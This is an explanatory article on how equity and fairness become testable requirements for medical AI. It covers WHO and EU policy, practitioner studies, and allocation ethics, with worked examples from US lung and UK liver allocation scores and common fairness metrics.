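# Equity, fairness and inclusiveness as requirements for medical AI

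## Medical AI and the values public policy sets for it

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in health data and uses them to make a prediction, rank patients or write text relevant to someone's care. Hospitals, insurers and public health agencies use it. Because it can work better for some groups of patients than for others, governments and health bodies ask that it be equitable, fair and inclusive. These are policy values, meaning aims that a law, agency or public body sets for health care. Before anyone can test for a value, someone has to turn it into a requirement, which is a statement about a system or an organisation that a test can show to be true or false. Much of the dispute over fairness in medical AI is about how to do this.

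### Kinds of medical AI

A risk score is a number, usually a probability, that indicates how likely something is to happen to a patient within a set time, such as sepsis in the next few hours or a return to hospital within 30 days. Image-reading systems report whether an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a picture of a mole shows disease. Both give an estimate about one patient without specifying what to do about it.

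Allocation rules rank patients for something scarce, such as a donor organ or a place in a care programme, often using a risk score as one input. Insurers use similar software for coverage decisions, such as whether to pay for a treatment or how many days in a nursing home to approve, so an error can lead them to refuse payment for a patient's care. Language models summarise records, draft replies to patients and answer medical questions. Their output is free prose, which is harder to mark right or wrong than a probability. Public health agencies work with whole populations, and *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) lists disease surveillance and the identification of vulnerable groups among the uses of AI in public health.

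The organisation that builds a system is its developer. The hospital, clinic or insurer that uses it is the deployer.

### From prediction to decision

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which high-risk patients to offer extra nursing support (home visits and regular phone calls). The developer picks a target, or label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict from past records. Here it might be an unplanned hospital admission within a year. The hospital wants to know who would benefit from a nurse, but no record holds that, so admission serves as a proxy, a measurable substitute. The trained model gives each patient a score. The hospital sets a threshold and flags patients who score above it, and a nurse phones them to offer a place.

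The model produces only the score. People choose the target, the threshold and the action, and any of these choices can produce unequal results even when the score is accurate. If nurses phone patients only in English and during working hours, the programme will miss people whom the model flagged correctly.

Suppose the hospital scores 200 patients before the programme starts and waits a year to see what happens.

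| Predicted risk of admission | Patients | Admitted within the year | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 25% | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| 75% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| All patients | 200 | 50 | 150 |

With the threshold at 50%, the hospital flags the 40 patients in the 75% row. The "condition" here is being admitted. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, 10 out of 150, or about 7%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, 30 out of 40, or 75%.

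If the hospital then finds money for 100 places and lowers the threshold to 20%, sensitivity rises to 90% (45 of 50), the false positive rate rises to about 37% (55 of 150), and positive predictive value falls to 45% (45 of 100). The model is the same in both cases, but the budget decision changes who gets missed and how many places go to people who would have stayed out of hospital anyway.

Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated because its predictions match the share of patients admitted to hospital in each row: 5% in the first, 25% in the second and 75% in the third. If 24 of the 60 patients in the second row had been admitted, the model would have predicted a 25% risk when the observed risk was 40%. Calibration concerns the scores, so moving the threshold does not change it.

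These quantities are also used in fairness metrics, the formulas that compare a model's results between groups of patients. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, examined 45 software-engineering reviews of fairness and found that the reviews' criteria are based on the true positive rate (another name for sensitivity), the false positive rate and positive predictive value.

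### What the policy texts ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first global report on AI in health on 28 June 2021, with six guiding principles (WHO, 2021). The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes the guidance in its own document (ITU, 2022). The fifth principle, "Ensure inclusiveness and equity", calls for health AI to encourage "the widest possible appropriate, equitable use and access", whatever a person's age, gender, income or ability. WHO also warns that a system for diagnosing skin cancer may give inaccurate results for patients whose skin colour was missing from its training data. According to the guidance, developers may need to oversample an under-represented group to reach "the same quality of results" for that group as for others.

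Quality could mean sensitivity, positive predictive value or calibration, and WHO does not choose between them or say how large a gap is too large. It comes closest to a requirement under a different principle, transparency, where it asks for tests broad enough to cover differences in performance by race, ethnicity, gender and age. An auditor could check whether a developer ran such tests, but whether the results were good enough would still be a matter of opinion. Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate. WHO's experts write that the principles are universal but their implementation may differ with cultural, religious and social context, and a body that advises nearly every country has reason to let others set the thresholds.

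In March 2023, two US federal health agencies, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities, held a meeting on health-care algorithms and racial disparities. Later that year, a workshop at the University of California, San Francisco, took up one of the meeting's themes, "Ensure accountability, equity, and justice in outcomes from healthcare algorithms." The workshop's report, by Fleisher, Kiser and colleagues (2024), has no legal force. Its glossary explains equity as "fairness and justice" in how people are treated and how resources are distributed, but leaves both of those terms undefined. The participants seem to have noticed the difficulty, because they recommended a dictionary of terms with "fairness" and "equity" as its first examples. One panelist raised the harder problem of what to do about a tool that falls short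 of equity but still improves on the standard of care. A definition of equity would have to specify whether to compare such a tool with an equitable ideal or with current care.

Europe has gone furthest towards making fairness legally binding. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) write that the European Union's AI Act creates a duty to audit high-risk systems "for biases that may lead to discrimination". An auditor with only that phrase to go on must still choose a measure of bias, and Ramadan and colleagues describe the available measures as contestable and hard to satisfy together.

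WHO has since issued further guidance on large multi-modal models, which are language models that also handle images and other kinds of data. According to UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, that guidance makes governments primarily responsible for setting standards. WHO suggests, for instance, that governments offer developers public computing power and data sets on condition that users adhere to ethical principles. Losing access would be a real penalty, but governments would first need a way to test whether users adhere to the principles.

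### From value to enforcement

Making a value binding takes five steps: naming it, defining it, stating a testable requirement, producing evidence and attaching a consequence. The nursing programme shows how many decisions these steps require.

The hospital's board resolves that the programme "shall serve patients equitably", which leaves open what "equitably" means. Ramadan and colleagues examine a similarly vague rule, that a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of financial background. They point out that "treated fairly" might refer to approval rates or to false positives, and that "financial background" might cover income, employment history or place of residence.

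The board has to define equity. It could mean allocating places in proportion to each group's size, giving equally sick patients an equal chance of a place, or giving priority to those in the worst health. The programme would admit different people under each definition.

For the third step, Ramadan and colleagues give a useful checklist. A well-specified fairness requirement names

- the people it protects,
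- the protected characteristics at stake (traits such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination),
- the data whose use is justified even if it leads to unequal results,
- the notion of fairness that should hold.

For the programme, such a requirement might read: "Among adult patients with a chronic illness who have an unplanned admission within a year, the share whom the model flagged shall not differ by more than five percentage points between racial groups or between the sexes. The model may use diagnoses and earlier admissions." A test can show whether the model meets this requirement. The five-point margin is arbitrary, so the board has to choose a margin and defend it. If some patients rarely reach a hospital when they are ill, admissions also understate their need, and a model could pass the test while overlooking them. Ramadan and colleagues describe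 a well-known similar case, in which an algorithm widely used in US hospitals took health-care costs as a proxy for medical need and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

The next step is to gather evidence, normally through subgroup evaluation, which reports a model's performance separately for each group of patients. The 200 patients in the table are far too few. Only 50 of them were admitted to hospital, and if 10 of those belong to a minority group, a single patient changes that group's sensitivity by ten percentage points, twice the permitted margin. Once the nurses start visiting, they will also prevent some admissions that the model correctly predicted, and those patients will look like false positives. The hospital would do better to test the model on many more records, all from before the launch.

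The last step is to set a consequence for failing the test, since without one the test is little more than a reporting exercise. The contract might let the hospital suspend the model or withhold payment until the developer closes the gap. In guidance included in the ITU text, WHO calls for redress for people harmed by algorithmic decisions, including compensation, "sanctions where necessary" and a guarantee of non-repetition.

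### Fairness requirements in software practice

Software engineers have begun to study how often anyone reaches the third step, and so far the answer seems to be seldom. In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) analysed 65 non-academic sources, such as industry guidelines, reports and blog posts, and extracted 686 relevant passages. Those that defined fairness mostly described it as non-discrimination or equal treatment, or said that it depends on context (18 passages each). Only eight gave a statistical definition. On what to do about fairness, 55 passages dealt with training models and correcting bias at that stage, while 14 dealt with requirements and policy principles, so engineers get much more advice on repairing a model than on deciding beforehand what it must achieve. Ricardo Baptista Leite,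 who heads HealthAI, argues for the opposite order. He says in Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* that technology has rarely had an equitable effect except where "equity was included by design".

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 AI practitioners from several fields. Ten reported no official documentation of fairness requirements. Three used explicit fairness metrics, 12 had little or no fairness evaluation, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy instead. When fairness competed with performance, usability or deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision.

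A model can be accurate and still be unfair, though one interviewee said of a Covid-19 data set that a model with accuracy above 80% is fair. In the nursing table, with the threshold at 50%, the model classifies 170 of the 200 patients correctly, an accuracy of 85%, but misses 20 of the 50 who end up in hospital. The accuracy would be the same even if all 20 belonged to one ethnic group.

The best evidence from health itself is a Dutch survey by Altamirano and colleagues, which received 73 valid responses from people working on machine learning in public health. About 70% had little or no training in fairness, and formal assessment was rare. When asked to define algorithmic fairness, 21 respondents mentioned equal treatment, 20 mentioned protected attributes, and five mentioned equity or disparities, although the policy texts prefer the word "equity". The researchers treat their sample as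 exploratory, so these figures are not estimates of national rates.

The evidence is limited, despite the number of papers. Ronnie de Souza Santos of the University of Calgary co-authored the review of reviews, the study of non-academic sources and the interview study, and most of the material comes from outside medicine. However, a separate group conducted the Dutch survey and found much the same gap.

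One explanation for why there are so few testable requirements is that the knowledge needed to write them is scattered across law, ethics and engineering. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that this scattering leaves requirements underspecified or impossible to verify. Disciplines also differ in what they look for. All 45 of the software-engineering reviews that Valença and de Souza Santos read define fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed. The 25 works they read from the humanities and social sciences stress structural inequality and power, and the question of which metrics to use did not apply to them.

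Who writes the requirements may matter too, though the evidence is slight. In an experiment by Magalhães and colleagues, 27 pairs of students ranked 24 proposed features for a fictional lending system. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member more consistently rejected the features that risked unfairness. However, the researchers grouped the pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, and students may not behave as professionals do.

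Incentives offer a simpler explanation. A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that teams would give fairness lower priority unless someone had explicitly framed it as a product requirement. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also said they had to justify fairness work against deadlines and budgets. The study concludes that without a government mandate, ethical principles remain largely voluntary and each organisation interprets them in its own way. Several interviewees wanted common benchmarks or standard oversight of the kind the AI Act proposes.

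## Equality, equity and priority for the worst off

Public health offers several definitions of equity, and they would have the hospital board in the nursing example do different things.

### Inequality, inequity and equal treatment

A health inequality is any measurable difference in health between people or groups. Sixty-year-olds have more heart disease than twenty-year-olds, and skiers break their legs more often than non-skiers, but hardly anyone finds either difference unjust. In a 1990 paper for WHO's European office, the public health researcher Margaret Whitehead used the word "inequity" only for differences that are unnecessary, avoidable and also unfair. On her account, differences caused by biological variation or freely chosen risks, such as skiing, do not usually count as inequities, but those caused by bad housing, dangerous work or poor access to basic care do.

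Her definition is close to ordinary usage but difficult to test, because someone has to show that a difference was avoidable and then get others to agree that it is unfair. In 2003, Paula Braveman and Sofia Gruskin proposed a more measurable definition of health equity as the absence of systematic disparities in health, or in its main social causes, between groups with more and less social advantage (wealth, power or prestige). An analyst then needs only a measure of health and a ranking of groups by advantage, and does not have to prove what caused the gap. However, this definition excludes some apparent injustices, such as the neglect of a rare disease that affects rich and poor alike.

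Equal treatment concerns procedure rather than health outcomes, and requires that patients with the same relevant medical facts get the same response. In the nursing programme, it would mean one threshold for everybody. To reduce inequality, a board would instead track the gaps in hospital admissions between groups, whatever their cause, including the gap between old and young. To reduce inequity, it would look only at gaps that follow social disadvantage, and might lower the threshold in poor districts, which would violate equal treatment.

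Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Advancing Health Equity through Multi-Level Fairness in Health Informatics*, define health equity as a fair and just opportunity for everyone to reach their highest health potential. They warn that a model may identify risk equally well across racial groups and still do little to improve equity if some of those patients cannot get good treatment afterwards. By that standard, the board would also have to check whether nurses visited the flagged patients and whether the visits helped.

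### Four rules for sharing care

Even an agreed definition leaves open how to divide a fixed number of places. Most proposals follow one of four rules, or mix them:

- Greatest total benefit: give each place to whoever gains the most health from it.
- Equal outcomes: use the places to bring people's health as close together as possible.
- Extra weight for the worse off: multiply each benefit by a weight that is larger the worse off the recipient is, and maximise the weighted total. Philosophers call this prioritarianism.
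- A minimum for everyone: lift people to a set floor first, and only then consider anything else.

Suppose a programme has 100 places and serves two districts with 100 eligible people each. People in district A have an average of 12.0 healthy years ahead of them, and people in the less healthy district B have 11.5. Each place adds 1.0 healthy year in A and 0.8 in B. Giving all the places to A adds 100 healthy years in total, splitting them evenly adds 90, and giving them all to B adds 80.

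| Rule | Places in A | Places in B | Healthy years gained | Average afterwards, A | Average afterwards, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 100 | 0 | 100 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| Equal outcomes | 17 | 83 | 83 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Years in B count 1.5 times | 0 | 100 | 80 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Minimum of 11.9 years | 50 | 50 | 90 | 12.5 | 11.9 |

The multiplier in the third row is an equity weight. A place in A is worth 1.0 and a place in B is worth 0.8 times the weight, so B comes first only if its years count more than 1.25 times as much as A's. In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the English health service pays for, began multiplying health gains by 1.2 for severe conditions and by 1.7 for the most severe. A weight of 1.2 would leave every place in A, and 1.7 would move every place to B.

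A fixed weight of 1.5 also overcorrects, because district B gets all 100 places and ends up healthier than A. Prioritarians therefore base the weight on how badly off a person is now and reduce it as that person's health improves. Weighting whole districts also gives extra priority to people in B who are in good health and none to people in A who are very ill.

The figure of 0.8 is also open to question, since perhaps a place achieves less in B because B has few clinics to follow up on what the nurse finds. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of systems that learn treatment and allocation policies from data, describes a loop in which giving a group fewer resources can lower the benefit analysts observe there, and the low benefit is then used to justify giving it even less. Zhao also finds that no single fairness metric settles an allocation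 dispute, because equal action, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health outcomes imply different policies.

### The levelling-down objection

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument against equal outcomes in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* If the programme could run only in district A, it would widen the gap between the districts from half a year to a year and a half. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that cancelling the programme would be an improvement in one respect, although it would take a healthy year from each of 100 people in A and give nothing to anyone in B. Parfit used the harsher example of blinding the sighted so that nobody sees better than the blind. He thought the priority view avoided this problem. It gives weight to benefits for the badly off but none to the gap itself, so it offers no reason to cancel a programme when nobody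 would gain.

Egalitarians have several replies. Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down can be better in one respect, but argues that it can still be plainly wrong overall because equality is only one value among several. He also rejects the assumption that a situation can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Many people think it is bad for the wicked to flourish while the good suffer, whether or not anyone would gain from a change. Andrew Mason makes the more modest reply that equality has value only where it benefits somebody. Other egalitarians object to how an inequality arose, not to the gap itself, so they would correct a gap caused by unjust housing policy but not necessarily one caused by bad luck.

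The priority view also faces an objection, which Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised in 2009. Someone choosing a treatment only for herself, without knowing how ill she will be, may reasonably pick the one that gives her the best expected health. A prioritarian stranger choosing for her would lean towards the treatment that helps if she turns out to be very ill, even though no one else's claims are at stake.

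None of these replies supports levelling down as a policy. The objection is a practical one for people who write requirements, because a hospital can meet a requirement based only on the gap between groups by making the better-off group worse off. Some fairness constraints equalise a model's results by lowering its accuracy for the group it served best. Adding a condition that no group may do worse than before would prevent this.

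### How the US built its lung score

Organ allocation is one field where public bodies have expressed such values as numbers. In the US, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which patients receive offers of donated lungs. Until March 2023, it sorted candidates into 36 classes, using factors such as blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them by medical priority only within each class. As Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a much sicker patient with a compatible blood type 251 nautical miles from the donor could not overtake one with an identical type at 249 miles.

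The replacement scores every candidate on a single scale from 0 to 100. OPTN's lung committee grouped the goals that federal regulation had set for organ allocation under five headings: medical urgency, survival after transplant, biological disadvantage (a blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors), access for children and for people who once donated an organ, and efficient placement, which in practice means distance.

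Analysts then fitted a points score to the old system to find out how much weight the existing rules gave each factor, which nobody had examined before. For lungs from adult donors, proximity made up 81% of the score, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%.

The committee then asked people what the weights should be. It used the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare attributes two at a time and their answers are converted into percentages. For example, someone who rates urgency twice as important as being a child and six times as important as distance, and being a child three times as important as distance, gives urgency a weight of 60%, being a child 30% and distance 10%. The 196 responses ranked children, survival before and after transplant, and biological disadvantage high. They ranked efficiency and past donation low, though responses from people connected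 with the organisations that recover organs did not.

In later simulations, 435 patients died on the waiting list under the old policy, compared with 260 under a policy that gave efficiency a 10% weight and weighted urgency and later survival equally. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival reduced deaths on the list to 231, but slightly more recipients died within two years of the transplant (23.7% against 23.4% with equal weights). The committee chose equal weights because they gave the best combined survival and because most participants thought urgency and later survival were equally important.

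The exercise informed the committee's choice of weights, but the committee did not always follow the participants. They favoured about 12% for past donors, and the committee gave 5%. It reasoned that past donors rarely need a lung and that any extra weight for them would have to be taken from another factor. The committee gave biological disadvantage 15%, although Miller and Alcorn report that participants gave it about 40%. The shares they cite from the exercise add up to more than 130%, so they cannot all belong to one set of weights.

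A formula turns the weights into a ranking. Each attribute has a rating between 0 and 100%, and a candidate's score is the sum of weight times rating over all the attributes. For urgency, with *d* as the number of days the patient can expect to live in the coming year without a transplant, OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives

rating = (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24.

A patient who is expected to die immediately is rated 100%, and one who is expected to live the full year is rated 0%. A patient expected to live half the year is rated only about 17%, because the rating rises more steeply as expected survival gets closer to zero. The rating for survival after transplant is linear and equals the expected days of life in the next five years divided by 1,826.

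The difference in shape is a deliberate value judgment. Miller and Alcorn treat later survival as a matter of utility, where every day counts the same. They treat urgency as a matter of equity, because with each day's delay a patient who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining access, while a patient who can wait 100 days loses only 1%. The score therefore combines different rules for sharing care. Survival points promote total benefit, urgency points favour the worse off, and biology points are meant to even out people's chances of a transplant.

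### Results since 2023 and the change of weights

Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared the first year of the new score with the year before. The transplant rate rose by 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. The combined rate of deaths on the list and removals of patients who had become too sick fell by 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. Survival six months after transplant stayed the same, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. These are before-and-after comparisons, so changes in clinical practice or donor supply may account for part of the gain, but the fall in deaths and removals is large enough that it is hard to dismiss.

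Patients with blood type O lost out at first. They can take lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to patients of any other blood type. OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* shows that transplants for type O patients fell from 646 to 601 in the first six months. This was partly because the simulations behind the weights had left out screening for incompatible blood types, as OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants Following Implementation of Lung* explains. OPTN found the mistake in July 2023 and had a new blood type scale in force on 27 September, after which the type O transplant rate returned to roughly its earlier level.

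The next change was more contentious. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of sequence, meaning that the organisations placing them had skipped people higher on the list. HRSA linked the rise to the new score, under which lungs travelled further and more hospitals appeared near the top of each list. The OPTN board then told the lung committee to consider ways to simplify the logistics of allocation. According to OPTN (2025), 12 committee members voted to monitor the trend for longer before making any change. Simulations suggested slightly fewer transplants for children and for the shortest candidates, and short stature already puts women at a disadvantage. When asked to name a fallback, nine members chose a 15% weight on efficiency and three abstained.

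Three days later the OPTN board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the new weights, which took effect in May 2026 and lapse after twelve months unless the board makes them permanent or replaces them.

| Attribute | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
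| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.9 |
| Past living donor | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

The differences look small, but together with a new distance scale they can reverse a ranking. Take two adults who get no points for height or antibodies. The nearer patient has blood type O, is listed 200 nautical miles from the donor, and can expect to live half of the coming year without a transplant and four of the next five years with one. The sicker patient has blood type A, is 750 miles away, and can expect to live a tenth of the year without a transplant and three of the five years with one. OPTN's formulas give these points:

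| | Nearer patient, old | Sicker patient, old | Nearer patient, new | Sicker patient, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.2 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 16.8 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.0 | 15.0 | 18.9 | 14.2 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Distance | 8.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 37.9 | 40.9 | 40.5 | 38.8 |

The sicker patient used to come first and now comes second.

Clinicians and patients objected in large numbers. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in opposing the change, and the society warned that the change could restrict access for type O patients and people with many antibodies. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, wrote in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that older patients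 already lose points because the score rewards predicted long-term survival, and that those who need lungs from far away would now lose more. HRSA's representative, however, had told the lung committee in November 2025 that allocation should be orderly and not arbitrary, and that out-of-sequence placement had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. Earlier in that meeting, one committee member had observed that compliance had improved over the previous two months without any change to the system.

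### The UK liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, began offering livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the time a patient is expected to live over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus the time expected without it. *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a guide from the liver disease charity PSC Support, lists the factors used to calculate the score, including the patient's age, time on the waiting list and blood test results, as well as characteristics of the donor.

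This is close to a pure rule of greatest total benefit. No committee set a weight for age, but the design includes one because it counts only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a benefit of 1.2 years. A 62-year-old can expect 1.5 and 4.2, a benefit of 2.7. The older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one might have lived for decades with it.

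Something like this seems to have happened. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients, that death rates evened out across the age range, and that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. Whether younger patients suffered an injustice therefore depends on which standard of fairness is applied. By the standard of equal outcomes on the waiting list, the score did well. Someone who counts whole lifetimes would object that a person who dies at 30 is worse off than one who dies at 62, having had far less life.

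*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), NHS Blood and Transplant's own evaluation, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and survival after transplant did not worsen. It concluded that the scheme had met its objectives and that the service would keep investigating signs that it disadvantaged some patients. These findings do not answer the complaint about age, which is about the objective itself rather than whether the scheme met it.

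The later changes were technical. NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records that the service updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the factor for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes unexpected results during work on the update, which led the service's advisers to choose a different group of patients as the baseline. These choices move people up and down the list, and hardly anyone outside the service could have followed them. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), written with other patient groups, complains that "the weight given to the TBS variables is not clear" and asks for peer review of the algorithm.

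### Are explicit weights better than implicit ones?

Every allocation system has weights, even if nobody has written them down. The old US lung rules put 81% of the weight on proximity, far more than participants in the weighting exercise endorsed. Once the weights were explicit, OPTN could simulate alternatives, and patients could see how many points they lost in the 2025 change. The UK score has an explicit aim, but its effective weight on age is implicit in a time limit and a set of statistical estimates, so researchers had to model the score to find that weight.

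However, writing down the weights does not expose everything. The US score gives adult candidates no points for their age, but age still affects the survival predictions, as the doctors in Tampa complained. The blood type screen was missing from the simulation code, so a reader of the published weights would not have noticed the omission.

Critics also object that explicit weights give false precision. OPTN's guide lists a weight of 23.6111 for urgency, and the full set adds up to 99.9999. The decimals come from shrinking the old weight of 25 to make room for efficiency, not from anyone judging urgency to be worth exactly that much. Scores also run to four decimal places, so the computer ranks one patient above another even when the difference is far smaller than the error in any prediction of survival. The forecasts behind the weights were rough too. Simulations predicted that the transplant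 rate would fall under the new score, but the actual rate rose.

A factor's weight is also a poor guide to its influence on rankings. Efficiency now carries 15 points, but a hospital next door to the donor scores only 2.25 points more than one 400 nautical miles away, while increasing the distance from 400 to 1,000 nautical miles removes another nine. The 18.9 points for children have no effect when every candidate is an adult. Members of the public need to see how a "15% weight on efficiency" changes actual rankings before their approval of it counts as approval of a policy.

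The remedy for false precision is to test a range of weights, as the lung committee did when it modelled efficiency at 10%, 15% and 20%. Zhao recommends making such tests a primary analysis. If small changes in the weights produce very different policies, the designers have found a problem with their specification and should not simply choose one of those policies. Vague or hidden weights would be no more accurate, and nobody could test them this way.

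The objection that people's stated preferences are unstable is harder to answer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% chose the same certain option when the outcomes were described as deaths. Discussion also changes people's answers. Paul Dolan, Richard Cookson and Brian Ferguson reported in 1999 that about half of the patients they recruited in York at first wanted to give smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs lower priority for care, and that many no longer wanted this after discussing it.

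A further weakness of the lung exercise is that its 196 participants chose to take part and their answers varied with their jobs, so a different mix of people would have produced different weights. That is a good reason not to present the result as a measurement of what the public wants, but a weaker reason to leave the weights unwritten, because officials and programmers who set them without asking anyone are open to the same framing effects and leave less of a record. The York study does cast doubt on using a one-off survey to ask people, and it may be better for them to deliberate first, as members of a public jury do.

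## Fairness as a measurable property of predictions

Organ allocation scores express values through explicit weights, but most medical models only estimate a risk, so researchers use fairness metrics to measure unfairness in the predictions. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 such metrics in 42 papers, only 19 of which had been proposed for health care. Many of the others come from computer science, where researchers tested them on problems such as credit scoring or predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most of the debate is about six definitions of fairness.

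Suppose a clinic gives the same test to two groups of 1,000 people. The disease affects 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. In both groups, the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 40 | 20 |
| Well and flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Well and not flagged | 720 | 810 |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |
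| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

Whether this test is fair depends on the definition.

### Six definitions of a fair prediction

In the formulas, P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a model to flag the same share of each group:

P(flagged | group 1) = P(flagged | group 2)

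Demographic parity requires that groups receive a benefit in proportion to their size. It does not use information about who is ill, and Matos and colleagues consider metrics of this kind more appropriate where the recorded outcomes may reflect unequal access to care. The clinic's test fails because it flags 24% of one group and 17% of the other, but a perfect test would also fail, because it would flag 20% and 10%. For breast cancer, parity between the sexes would mean recalling the same share of men as of women, although nearly all the patients are women. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that a model can reach parity by choosing the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other, which happens easily when the developer has little data on the second group.

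They proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity:

P(flagged | ill, group 1) = P(flagged | ill, group 2)

If a model detects the same share of true cases in every group, people who need care have the same chance of getting it. However, this definition of fairness does not cover false positives among healthy people. A cancer screening model could find 80% of tumours in both groups and still flag three times as many healthy people for biopsy in one group as in the other.

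Equalized odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates:

P(flagged | well, group 1) = P(flagged | well, group 2)

Equalized odds requires a test to have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. Once we know whether a patient is ill, the chance of an error then no longer depends on the patient's group. The clinic's test meets both conditions exactly, but most of the people it flags in group 2 are well, which matters a great deal if the next step is surgery. Flagging a random 5% of people would also satisfy equalized odds, since both rates would be 5% in every group. Matos and colleagues advise against this metric for clinical models because combining the two rates makes the result hard to interpret.

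A doctor looking at a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. Predictive parity requires that likelihood, the positive predictive value, to be equal:

P(ill | flagged, group 1) = P(ill | flagged, group 2)

Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct in every group, so that nobody has reason to take it less seriously in some patients. The model here fails this test, because 67% of the people it flags in group 1 are ill, compared with 47% in group 2. However, predictive parity does not account for the ill people a model misses. If a model flagged only three people in group 2 and two of them were ill, it would match the 67% in group 1 while missing 98 of the 100 ill people in group 2.

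Calibration within groups extends the same idea to the whole range of scores. For every score *s*,

P(ill | score = *s*, group 1) = P(ill | score = *s*, group 2) = *s*

Risk scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 20% of the people given a risk of 20% are ill. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that otherwise whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. A calibrated model may still be unable to tell patients in the same group apart. If 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are ill, a model that gave everyone their group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated. A clinic that treated patients above 15% would then treat all of group 1 and nobody in group 2, not even the 10% who are ill.

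Individual fairness compares pairs of patients and leaves groups out of it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express the rule of treating like cases alike as

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *d* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much patients *x* and *y* differ in ways relevant to the decision. *M* gives the probability of each possible decision for a patient, and *D* is the distance between the two patients' probabilities. If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of being flagged may differ by at most ten percentage points.

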